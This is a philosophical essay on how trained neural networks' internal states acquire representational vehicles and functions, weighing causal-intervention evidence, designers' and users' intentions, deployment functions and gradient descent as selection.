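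A third approach is to use a theory of content that does not rest on causal role alone, and reject any division that gives states the wrong contents. The theory would have to cover the intermediate states, because the two formulas for A, B and C give the inputs and outputs the same contents. Teleosemantic theories could do this, but they assign content to things that have functions, so they need candidate vehicles to begin with. They are therefore better suited to ruling out candidates than to identifying them.

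### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and ask more of a good explanation. They say we almost always want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after further training, so a division into vehicles is better if it helps us predict this. If we only wanted to explain a fixed set of answers by one network at one moment, they find it hard to see what more we could want than a map that predicts the result of every intervention.

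They give the example of a child who has learned the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the comparison circuit, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we took to represent sameness represents it only within a narrower domain. Trying new inputs therefore tests a claim about content as well as one about the vehicle.

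The idea has some experimental support. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks. They first used linear maps to find activation subspaces for the variables of a plausible algorithm. Then, for each new input, they copied its activations in such a subspace into runs on other inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the output changed as it should under the algorithm, they predicted that the model would answer the new input correctly.

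They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change to the inputs | Causal variables | Best score from confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a given range? (new currency format) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
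| Who received the object? (names from another language) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Questions on material the model should have unlearned (longer prompts) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The causal method was best in eight of ten altered settings and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. On familiar inputs its advantage was less consistent. One would expect this if many internal states correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs but few of them help produce those answers.

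However, Huang and colleagues compared states that affect the answer with states and scores chosen without regard to their causal role. The triviality problem calls for comparing rival divisions that predict interventions equally well, which they did not do. They do suggest a way to use their method for this: when two candidates do equally well on interventions, we might prefer the one that better predicts the model's success. They found that some subspaces in early layers scored highly on interventions but predicted correct answers poorly, perhaps because the model computes those variables whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

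Sutter and colleagues came closer to the test we need. In their main experiment on language models, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer found the algorithm in an untrained model. In a trained model it still scored perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing with new names showed that the result for the untrained model was spurious, but gave no reason to prefer linear maps for the trained one.

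The test also depends on which new inputs we choose. In the experiment with A, B and C, the researchers scored the maps on fresh examples, and both formulas still did almost perfectly. Those examples came from the same distribution as the training examples, so less familiar ones might have distinguished the formulas. But two divisions could also keep yielding the same predictions however many inputs we tried.

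### Several kinds of vehicle and several divisions

If two divisions keep yielding the same predictions, perhaps we do not need to choose between them. But "pluralism" about vehicles can mean two things, which are easy to confuse.

One view is that a network contains vehicles of several kinds. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should distinguish the contents stored in a transformer's weights from those of its activations, and that some content is in the relations between activations. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, compute such relations. A head transforms the activations at two positions into two vectors and takes their dot product, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) the dot product is 4, and for (1, 2) and (−2, 1) it is 0. These numbers determine how much information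 the head takes from each position.

According to Mallory, a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. The distance between two activation patterns does not represent anything merely because a researcher can measure it. Attention heads meet this condition because they compare patterns, but a recurrent network that compresses its input into a single state has no operation for comparing earlier patterns. The condition is a useful constraint on vehicles in general, and it would count against many of the gerrymandered maps, because nothing in the network performs the operations they describe.

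A network could still have a single correct division into vehicles. Mallory compares a network to a natural language, which has words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true or false, and ways of marking whether someone is asserting or asking. A complete inventory of the language would list all of these. Similarly, a realist could hold that there is one complete list of a transformer's vehicles, which includes weights, directions and relations.

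Williams and colleagues make a different claim, which does challenge realism. They reject what they call "the One True Decomposition" and hold that the right division depends on what we want to explain or do. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and also the product of another, made up of ion channels. On this view, feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide one latent into several, does not necessarily mean that the method has failed.

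The case is most persuasive when researchers have different aims for the same network. Suppose one researcher wants to stop a model from mentioning blue squares, and another wants to know how it will handle a colour and shape that did not appear together in its training data. A latent for "blue square" may suit the first researcher, while the second needs separate latents for colours and shapes. Some networks also seem to allow more than one description even when the aim is fixed. In the largest of the recurrent networks, separate directions did only slightly better than the onion code, and it would be odd to call the onion code simply false on that basis.

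But an aim does not make every division acceptable. The non-linear map for the untrained model is a bad choice if the aim is to predict behaviour on new names. The comparison with levels of mechanism does not fit every case either. An organ and its cells can both exist, but the two formulas for A, B and C describe rival ways to reach an answer, and the researchers had built one of them into each network.

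Pluralism is also in tension with Williams and colleagues' own definition, on which a vehicle has the function of encoding content. How far pluralism goes therefore depends partly on what fixes function. If training gives a state its function, a researcher's aims can affect which vehicles are worth studying but not which vehicles exist. If functions are instead contributions to a capacity that we choose to analyse, choosing another capacity can change the functions, and with them the vehicles.

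### The comparison with brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, with much poorer access to the systems they study. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace considers experiments in which researchers modify animals so that active neurons produce a fluorescent protein. They might use this to find the group of neurons that stores a particular memory. But the vehicle could be the arrangement of the active neurons, the connections between them, or their connections to other regions. For a single neuron, it could be each electrical spike, the pattern of spikes, or the average spike rate.

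This is a difficulty for realists about vehicles who are not realists about contents. Frances Egan holds that the vehicles are real, but that the contents researchers assign to them partly reflect the researchers' explanatory purposes. It seems, then, that she cannot use a theory of content to choose between rival divisions. Daniel Burnston is also a realist about vehicles, but argues that separate parts of the brain do not carry separate contents. He takes analyses of whole populations of neurons to show that each part contributes to a shared state space, and that the population's path through that space varies with the task. Directions and curves in a network's activation space fit this picture better than single units do.

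Mace argues that the usual reason to believe a vehicle is real is that researchers can find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools. To do this, they must decide which differences to ignore. They coarse-grain their data by smoothing out the timing of spikes or averaging over groups of animals. She thinks this is good scientific practice but does not support realism, because nothing independent settles which differences matter. Appealing to a vehicle's effects would not help either, since current interventions on brains are too imprecise to show exactly what caused those effects.

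Some of these problems disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can record every activation, so they don't have to infer which units were active from a proxy. They can change one number and leave the rest alone. With the weights frozen and any randomness switched off, the same input always produces the same activations, so finding a pattern again in the same network is trivial. An ordinary feedforward network has no spikes, so researchers don't have to ask whether spike timing matters. They can also test a coarse-graining directly by replacing each pattern with its simplified version and checking whether the output changes.

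The theorem shows that better instruments would not remove the choice of mapping. Sutter and colleagues could read and set every activation in their networks, and still found incompatible algorithms that fitted the same network. Someone also still has to choose the grain, by deciding how large a dictionary to use or how small a difference to ignore. Finding the same vehicle in another system remains a problem too, because anyone who says that two separately trained networks both have a vehicle for fur needs a standard of similarity, just as a neuroscientist does when comparing two mice.

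## The view that designers' intentions fix the function of a trained system

If we knew what the parts of a network were supposed to do, it would be easier to choose between rival ways of dividing the network into vehicles and to say which states are errors. Because networks are artefacts, the obvious place to look for these functions is in the intentions of the people who make and use them.

The best case for this view comes from devices that have never worked. In 1903, Samuel Langley twice launched a pilot over the Potomac River in an aeroplane called the Aerodrome, and both times it fell into the water. No powered aeroplane had yet carried a person in controlled flight, so the Aerodrome could not have been copied from one that had. Nor did it contribute to any flight itself. Yet its function was clearly to carry a person through the air, and it was defective because it could not. Langley's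 intention easily explains this, but theories that base function on past success or present contribution have trouble explaining it.

Ordinary breakdowns are less decisive evidence for this view. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, holds that an artefact can have a function it cannot perform, as a broken television or a worn-out bulb does. But earlier televisions and bulbs performed these functions, so a theory based on selection can also assign them to the ones that no longer work.

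The view also seems right about networks that fail. Suppose engineers train a network to find cracks in photographs of bridges, and it ends up doing no better than guessing. We would call it a bad crack detector rather than a good source of random labels. Similarly, if the makers of the hand-built network for comparing shapes and faces wanted it to compare both pairs, the damaged version's four wrong answers are errors, however well the rival circuit predicts its behaviour. De Ridder makes a similar point about technology in general, arguing that an explanation of how a device works can "pass the normativity buck" to a theory of function.

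### What makers have to intend and believe

Risto Hilpinen, Randall Dipert and Amie Thomasson each proposed conditions for being an artefact, or an artefact of a certain kind. Hilpinen held that an artefact's existence and some of its properties must depend on its author's intention to make a thing of some kind. The author must also accept the result as fitting a description that was part of this intention. For Dipert, an artefact in the full sense is something that a person modified for a use and also meant others to recognise as modified for a use.

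Thomasson holds that a thing is, for example, a chair only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a chair. The maker must have a substantial idea of what chairs are, which must largely match that of any earlier makers, and must try to realise this idea by giving the object the relevant features. These conditions mainly concern what a thing is, and its function depends on what the maker meant it to do.

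The Aerodrome does not clearly meet the "largely successful" condition, though Thomasson could reply that Langley did succeed in making something with wings and an engine. A trained classifier, taken as a whole, meets all of these conditions. Its hidden units meet them less well, because the engineers did not give the units most of the features that matter to how they work.

In *Produced to Use*, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2009) characterise artefacts as objects embedded in use plans. A use plan is a series of actions for reaching a goal, in which one or more objects are used. For a kettle, the plan is to fill it, switch it on and wait. *Use plans* explains that Houkes and Vermaas see engineering design as fundamentally the construction and communication of such plans, which we can judge by their effectiveness and efficiency.

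Their ICE theory combines intentional, causal-role and evolutionary elements. It sets out when an agent can ascribe a capacity to an artefact as its function. The agent must believe that the artefact has the capacity when someone carries out the plan, and that if the plan succeeds, it will be partly because of that capacity. The agent must be able to justify both beliefs with science, tests or testimony. The people who developed the plan must also have selected the artefact for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

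Because the ICE theory requires justified beliefs, nobody who knows modern physics could ascribe to a perpetual-motion machine the function of running for ever. If intentions were enough, the machine would have that function, since its inventor intended it to. Trained networks can easily meet the theory's conditions, however. If a company tells clinics how to photograph a mole, upload the picture and read the label, and can point to good test results, the classifier's function is to label moles, even if nobody knows how it does so.

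One objection is that these are conditions for ascribing a function, which may differ from the conditions for having one. Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, complains that the research programme behind the theory deals mainly with ascriptions and justified beliefs, and so fails to explain convincingly what artefacts are. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, notes that engineers assume both artefacts and their components have functions, and asks what "having" one means. The difference matters for vehicles because, if a vehicle is a state that has the function of carrying content, we need to know which functions the state has, not just which ones someone could reasonably ascribe to it.

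An engineer's thoughts can help explain what a network represents without circularity, but a general theory of content must also explain where those thoughts get their own content. Ruth Millikan traces intentions back to natural selection. In her example, selection preserved a mechanism in chameleons that matches the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If a chameleon sits on something that no chameleon has met before, its skin takes on a new pattern. The pattern has no history of selection, but it gets the function of matching that surface from the mechanism that produced it. Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

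Millikan thinks intentions work in much the same way. Selection preserved our capacity to form intentions because people who had them often brought about what they intended. Each intention therefore has the function of getting itself carried out, and the device it produces has the derived function of doing what its maker intended. The Aerodrome would then have a function, although it had no successful predecessors. Millikan also allows artefacts to have selected functions, because people reproduce designs that work.

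### Whether designers have any privilege over users

Langley was both the maker of the Aerodrome and the person who wanted it to fly. Makers and users are usually different people, and they may want different things. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that some philosophers think designers' intentions determine an artefact's function, while others look to the practices and goals of its users.

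Daniel Dennett argued in 1990 that designers' intentions are not relevant. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses two of his examples: someone buys an old-fashioned iron to use as a doorstop, and someone anchors a boat with a large mainframe computer. In both cases, the designer's intentions do not help us predict what the object will do.

These examples show that users can give an object a new function, but they do not show that it loses its old one. If the iron slides across a polished floor, it is a poor doorstop, but that is no reason to call it a defective iron. Vermaas and colleagues also point out that Dennett often still referred to designers. When he explained how to predict a chess computer, he appealed to knowledge of how it was designed. For organisms, he spoke of "Mother Nature" as the designer.

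One proposal splits Dennett's "design stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as designed, into two. On the teleological design stance, we treat a thing's parts as having functions relative to some purpose, but need not suppose that anyone planned them. On the intentional designer stance, we also suppose a designer with goals and beliefs. People studying a trained network can take the first stance towards its inner parts even when it would be false to suppose that such a designer planned them. But this is not much help with errors, because predictions from Dennett's design stance assume that every part is working properly, and when one is not, he recommends using physics to make predictions instead.

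Lynne Rudder Baker held that whether an artefact malfunctions depends on the intentions of its designers or users. Her view leaves open what to do when these intentions conflict. Designers usually have a kind of authority, and *Knowledge of artefact functions* suggests why. We know what most artefacts are for mainly through testimony and a social division of labour, so we rely on people who know more about them.

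That is an advantage in knowledge, and users can acquire it too. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, describe designing as starting from users' goals and developing plans for reaching them. A person who finds a good new use for an old object and teaches it to others has done much of what designers do. This happens all the time with language models. One company trains a model, another turns it into a travel assistant, and a customer uses the assistant to practise Spanish. It would be arbitrary to count only the first company's purposes.

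### Hurshman's argument about inner parts

All of this concerns whole artefacts, but vehicles are parts. In the 2024 article "Do opaque algorithms have functions?", published in the journal *Synthese*, C. Hurshman argued that intentions do not reach the parts of opaque networks, whose workings even their engineers do not understand. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, summarises the argument before replying to it. Spelled out from that summary, it is roughly this:

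1. A part has an intended function only if someone intends it to do something in particular.
2. To intend this, a person needs certain beliefs about the part, such as that it can do the thing and that this will help the whole device to work.
3. Engineers lack these beliefs about the inner components of an opaque network.
4. So these components have no intended functions.

The ICE theory shows why someone might accept the second premise. A direction in a hidden layer would meet none of the theory's conditions. When the engineers release the network, they have no beliefs about what the direction can do, and therefore none to justify, and they did not select it for anything. The argument does not affect the function of the whole network, since the engineers do have beliefs about that.

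The third premise is broadly right, but it has exceptions. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers have to discover how a trained system is organised, as life scientists do with organisms. But engineers include attention heads in a transformer so that information can move between positions in a text, although they do not decide what any particular head will move. And when Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two logical formulas, they chose which units would carry each intermediate result, so those units had intended functions in the most direct sense.

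The premise can also stop being true. Li and colleagues looked for "black" and "white" in the Othello network, and Nanda and colleagues later found directions for "mine" and "yours". If a part has an intended function only when someone has the right belief about it, then the "mine" direction had no intended function before that discovery, although the network was already using it to predict moves. A strict intention theorist could accept this and reply that the iron also became a doorstop only when somebody used it as one. But the discovery by itself did not put the direction to a new use. And if the direction's function had begun with the discovery, we could not use that function to explain the network's earlier mistakes.

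### Deployment functions and Roman concrete

Williams rejects the first premise in the abstract of a talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). Williams defines an AI system as having a deployment function to do something if agents design, deploy or use it to do that. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F. The agents' intention concerns only the whole system, and what a component contributes is a matter of fact, whether or not anyone knows about it.

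The main example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Mineralogists who studied it in 2017 traced this to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. Yet Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because forming them contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. In the same way, the directions for "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network could have a function because they contribute to predicting legal moves, whatever Li and colleagues believed about the network.

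This example shows that a part can do something useful without anyone's knowledge, but it shows less clearly that intentions give the part a function, because Roman builders presumably kept using mixtures that lasted. If so, the minerals also helped to explain why the recipe survived, and someone who thinks that functions come from selection can say that this is why they have one. We can separate the two explanations by considering the first batch, made before anyone knew it would last. The minerals still help it resist the sea, but it is less obvious that they are *for* this, and a supporter of causal-role functions could describe the case just as well without saying that they are.

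Millikan's account suggests another way around Hurshman's argument. Engineers may have no intentions about individual directions, but they do intend the training program to produce whatever inner workings will lower the error. The program is then like the chameleon's mechanism, and the parts it produces could have derived functions even though nobody foresaw them. But the functions of the parts would then depend on the purpose of the training program, which may differ from what later users want. Williams's account deliberately leaves out training, so a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next token.

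### Whether the parts can malfunction

Williams sets three requirements for an account of function meant to explain representation in AI. It should specify what a part is supposed to do, allow for misrepresentation, and suit the kinds of explanation researchers want. Williams thinks causal-role functions fail the first requirement because they don't allow for malfunction. On the deployment account, the whole system is supposed to do something, so a part that "fails to make its characteristic contribution" malfunctions. If that contribution was to carry information about something, the part misrepresents.

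The definition gives a part a function if it contributes by doing F. Taken literally, this means that a part that is not doing F has no function to fail at. The word "characteristic" matters because, to allow for malfunction, we have to look at what the part usually does.

In the damaged network, the third and fourth hidden units together correctly indicate whether the faces match, except on the four inputs that the network gets wrong. We can reasonably say that the pair characteristically contributes information about whether the faces match, and that it misrepresents the faces on those four inputs.

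The rival content, "not a smile followed by a frown", fits the other twelve inputs equally well. But the intended task gives us a reason to prefer the simpler content, because the right answer depends on whether the faces match. Shea similarly requires a cluster's content to be relevant to what the outputs represent. Appealing to the intended task therefore has an advantage over appealing to causal facts alone.

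The fourth unit on its own, however, has never contributed anything, because of the weight that training left at 0, so it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction. If an engineer had written the network by hand and mistyped that weight, the unit would have been defective from the start, because the engineer meant it to respond to a frown followed by a smile. The argument from the Aerodrome therefore supports attributing intended functions to whole networks and to parts that someone planned, but not to parts that training produced.

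This seems right for the failed crack detector. It is supposed to find cracks, but we have no reason to assign functions to its units if none of them helps it do so. This also fits Shea's objection to treating units in an untrained network as vehicles. The result is harder to accept when a single fault disables the whole network. If the output weights of the hand-built network were all 0, it would answer yes every time, and the first hidden layer would contribute nothing, even though that layer would still respond to the shapes and faces exactly as before. We could say that the layer would contribute if the output weights were as they should be, but in a trained network nobody intended the weights to have any particular values.

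If a part works for a year and then breaks, we would want to call that a malfunction, which means taking into account what the part did before. So deployment functions probably depend on some history, even if they don't depend on how the network was trained.

This view also assumes that when a system is supposed to do something, any part that helps it do so is supposed to help, and it is not clear that this is always true. In 1973, Larry Wright described a small nut that works loose in an engine and happens to land under a screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The engine is supposed to run smoothly, and the nut helps by adjusting the valve. On Williams's definition, adjusting the valve is therefore the nut's function, and the nut has failed if it falls out. Wright thought, plausibly, that the nut's contribution was only an accident.

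Williams could accept that the nut has this function for as long as it stays there, or require that the contribution not be an accident. A natural way to distinguish a direction in a trained network from the nut is that training kept the direction for what it contributed. But then part of the function comes from training after all. Without that requirement, a component's deployment function looks like a causal-role function with a purpose for the whole added. That purpose is still useful, because it identifies the capacity that matters and gives us a standard for the output. The goal-contribution account in The Brains Blog's *Teleological Functions* (2021) faces a similar choice, because it also ties the functions of parts to something the whole is for.

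Williams thinks deployment functions meet the third requirement better than selected functions do, though both can meet the other two. Researchers who study the insides of models usually want to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. Williams cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) for these aims, which mostly concern how a model performs in its current use, not how it came to be that way. This is a good reason for engineers to be interested in deployment functions, but it is weaker evidence about what fixes content, because people can have practical reasons to study a state regardless of what made it a representation. The Pioneer Centre for AI's research programme *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, whose members include Williams, still lists the role of user and designer intentions among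 its questions.

### Several users and conflicting purposes

The definition of a system's deployment function is very broad, since agents need only design, deploy *or* use the system for something. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to help people write emails but to refuse requests for fraudulent ones, and a criminal uses it to write fraudulent ones anyway. The chatbot has both functions. A direction that carries information about whether a request is harmful helps the chatbot serve the company's purpose but hinders the criminal's. If the direction misses a harmful request, the chatbot fails at the company's purpose and does what the criminal wanted.

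There is no contradiction if functions are always relative to somebody's purpose. We already talk this way about an iron that is useless for shirts but makes a good doorstop. But to say what the chatbot is *really* supposed to do, we need to rank the purposes, which the definition doesn't do. The conditions of the ICE theory would exclude some uses, such as those that nobody has reason to think will work. They wouldn't exclude criminal uses in general, because criminals also have working plans and share them.

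Relative functions cause more trouble when they have to fix content. Suppose a language model has a direction that varies with how angry a writer seems. A company uses the model to answer complaints, and the direction helps it reply tactfully. A school uses the same model to mark essays, and the direction only leads it to give angry essays lower marks. The direction is useful to the company, so it can have the function of carrying information about anger there, but it has no such function at the school, where it contributes nothing useful.

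Suppose the direction responds to sarcasm as if it were anger. On this account, the model misrepresents the customer as angry when this happens with a complaint, but it misrepresents nothing when this happens with an essay, even if the activations are the same. Yet the school's engineers would naturally explain the essay's low mark by saying the model mistook sarcasm for anger. Deployment functions were meant partly to help predict and fix such failures, and here the account rules out the most useful explanation.

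One possible repair is to say that a part with a function in any one deployment has that function in all of them. The direction in the school's copy would then represent anger because of what it does for the other company. But what it represents would depend on customers elsewhere, and could change if that company cancelled its contract. Another repair is to appeal to the developer's more general purpose, such as answering whatever people reasonably ask. That purpose would apply to every copy, but it is so broad that many parts would help with some requests and hinder others, and we would need a way to weigh the help against the harm. Training offers a more stable basis, because all copies with the same weights have the same training history, whoever is using them.

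## The view that training history fixes function

On this view, which comes from selection accounts of biological function, training gives a direction in a network's activation space its function. A direction that misrepresents sarcasm as anger therefore makes the same error whether a company uses the network to answer complaints or a school uses it to mark essays.

### Functions from copying and from feedback

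On Millikan's theory, a thing has the direct proper function of doing F, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists partly because they did. A baby's heart that has never beaten properly still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and this helped to produce the baby. The earlier things need not have succeeded often. Most sperm never reach an egg, but sperm have the function of fertilising eggs because a few did. A chameleon's new skin pattern copies no earlier pattern, so Millikan has to derive its function from the mechanism that produced it.

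A network's hidden units don't usually descend from earlier hidden units, so direct proper functions fit them poorly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories on which learning also gives things functions. Dretske, for example, appealed to conditioning. Suppose a rat gets food when it presses a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already occurs when the light is on, but it doesn't affect what the rat does. Conditioning then connects this state to the pressing because the state indicates the light, which gives the state the function of indicating the light.

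Shea brought these sources of function together in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On his account, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if the outcome has been stabilised by natural selection, by its contribution to the organism's survival, or by learning from feedback. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. Shea calls a stabilised outcome a stabilised function, and he calls an outcome that is robust and either stabilised or deliberately designed a task function. As Landau and Keren note, this makes room for systems that never evolved, so long as their internal states reliably help to guide successful behaviour.

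On Shea's view, therefore, function can come from training, designers' intentions or both. If engineers design a classifier to label moles, and feedback also trains it to do so, it has that function on both grounds. Either way, the function applies first to what the whole system achieves. An internal state then gets its content from the information that explains how the system achieves it.

Artefacts have histories of copying too. Beth Preston argued in 1998 that they get their proper functions from the purposes for which people reproduced earlier examples, so a plate is for serving food even if its present owner uses it for something else. Crawford Elder similarly treats many artefacts as belonging to "copied kinds". A worker who stamps out screwdriver blades without knowing what they are for still makes screwdrivers, because the factory is copying a design that lasted because it turned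 screws.

This view has trouble explaining the functions of artefacts that have never worked. Langley's Aerodrome had no successful predecessors to copy. People also kept making amulets against illness for centuries, though none ever prevented it. Preston calls functions of this kind phantom functions, and they suggest that what people believe about an artefact sometimes matters more to its function than what its predecessors did.

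A developer may train several versions of a model, keep the one with the best test results, and run copies of it on thousands of machines. This is selection among real variants, and it could give the whole model a function. It is much less informative about the functions of the model's parts, because copying a model copies every weight in it, useful or not, so we have to look at training to find those functions.

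### What training is supposed to select

In his 2021 article "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines", Patrick Butlin started from the function of a whole system and asked what information the system needs to perform it. A chatbot that diagnoses patients needs information about their symptoms, so it is likely to have internal states that represent things like red skin. The function of the language model GPT-3 was to predict words, so Butlin concluded that it represented only words and other features of language.

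GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test, but Butlin argues that it could do this by tracking which sentences are common. To say who was king of England before John, it only needs to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, and it can be expected to repeat popular misconceptions too. People also use the model to find out facts, but Butlin calls this an expedient function, meaning a use that did not shape the artefact, and holds that only functions that did shape it can fix content.

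In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a more favorable conclusion about whether language models can represent the world. They argue that for an internal state to represent something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and a process such as evolution or training must have selected it for carrying that information.

The information can be indirect. A language model has no direct contact with dogs, but people who have encountered dogs wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others.

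Selection is harder to establish, and they argue for it separately in the two main stages of training. They are more confident in their argument about fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune chatbots to meet standards that include factual accuracy, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. If a state lasts through fine-tuning because the information it carries helps the model give true answers, it has the function of carrying that information.

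Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to determine whether a model represents anything, since most of its abilities come from earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, because simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without such states.

That reply seems right, but the argument is weaker at another point, because the people who rate answers during fine-tuning can only reward what seems true to them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe fine-tuning, only half in jest, as training models to tell people what they want to hear. If raters share a false belief about medicine, a state that tracks their belief will do better than one that tracks the facts. The argument therefore works best where raters check answers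 against the world, or where a program does, for example by running code the model has written.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough, though more tentatively and mainly for closed domains like board games. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but states that track the board help it do so. They think training could therefore have selected those states for tracking the board.

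Butlin's point about misconceptions helps explain why games are the best case. The moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, so a state that tracks the board can never do worse at prediction than one that tracks what people write about it. When a text about kings or diseases is wrong, however, a state that tracks the facts can do worse than one that tracks what people write. Still, Butlin's inference from a linguistic task to purely linguistic contents seems too quick. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, representing the world could be an efficient way to predict the next word, for instance in a physics textbook. Hearts are for pumping blood even though natural selection favoured them for their effect on reproduction, and a state could equally be for tracking the world even though training favoured it for its effect on prediction.

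Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, represents anything beyond patterns in pictures and text. Their reason is that the matching task sets no standard of success beyond matching. But tracking dogs would seem to help a model match a photograph with "a dog on a beach", much as tracking the Othello board helps a model predict moves. It is hard to see why the argument should succeed for Othello and fail for CLIP.

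Goldstein and Levinstein hold that training selects weights, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss, the error that training measures. Other philosophers disagree about what training selects. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that it selects internal states, while Butlin holds that it shapes a whole system, whose parts get their functions from what the system needs.

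### Whether gradient descent is selection

A network might have a single weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². If training starts at w = 1, the loss is 4 and its slope is 2(1 − 3) = −4. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 then moves the weight to 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4.

Suppose a program instead makes two variants of the network, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and keeps the better one. The losses are 5.76 and 2.56, so it keeps 1.4. The result is the same, but only this program made and discarded another variant. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if the weight were slightly different, without making a network with that weight.

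The match also depends on the spacing of the variants. Starting from w = 2.9, the same spacing gives variants of 2.5 and 3.3, and the program would keep 3.3. A gradient step would give 2.92, which is much closer to the ideal value of 3.

Goldstein and Levinstein concede that training differs from natural selection in one way, since mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. They don't think this matters to a theory of content, because both are optimisation processes that create a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

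They are right that variation need not be random. If mutations had tended to be useful, hearts would still exist because they pump blood. But this does not show that selection can happen without variants. The appeal to optimisation is also too permissive, since it would imply that a ball rolling to the lowest point of a bowl is supposed to end up there.

Justin Garson's account of selection is stricter than this, though looser than the usual biological one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson would count differential retention as selection, where some things last and others don't because of what they do, even if nothing is copied. This could cover changes in the brain. In a young animal, for example, several nerve fibres connect to the same muscle fibre and compete until only one is left. Garson also requires a population whose members affect one another's chances.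 Without this requirement, a hard rock on a beach would have the function of being hard, because it outlasts the soft ones.

A lone weight has no rivals and so fails Garson's test. But most networks have many units, and these can compete. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two hidden units, and should be 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for other pictures. The dog unit has an activation of 1 on every dog picture and 0 on the rest. The noise unit has an activation of 1 on half the dog pictures and half the others, so it carries no information about dogs. There are four training pictures, one for each combination of activations. Both output weights start at 0, and training changes nothing else. With the squared errors added up and a rate of 0.1, gradient descent gives these weights:

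| Steps of training | Weight from the dog unit | Weight from the noise unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The noise unit's weight rises at first, because the unit is active on one of the dog pictures and a higher output there reduces the error. As the dog unit takes over, the noise unit increasingly just adds error, and its weight falls back towards 0. Without the dog unit, the noise unit's weight would have settled at 0.5. The two units therefore compete, and the dog unit's success causes the noise unit's decline. The dog unit's connection lasts because the unit carries information about dogs. This looks like differential retention in Garson's sense, although it involved no copying or random change.

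Something similar can happen to whole mechanisms. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and others trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the training answers and did badly on new problems. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that worked on new problems, and it then lost the components that had stored the memorised answers. Both mechanisms gave the right answers in training, so accuracy alone cannot explain why only one lasted. The objective also penalised large weights, and this penalty was presumably larger for memorising than for the general method.

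It therefore seems fair to call gradient descent selection when parts of a network compete, but less fair when a single weight moves towards its best value. Shea's account has weaker requirements than Garson's, because feedback must have stabilised an outcome but there need not be a population. Even the single weight might qualify on that account, and we would need some other reason to exclude the ball in the bowl. One possible reason is that the ball has no output, whereas the weight changes because of its effect on the network's output.

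The example also shows why selection must be combined with information. If training had stopped after two steps, the noise unit would have had a weight of 0.24 because raising the weight had lowered the error. Selection alone might then give the unit the function of signalling dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition rules this out, because the unit carries no information about dogs.

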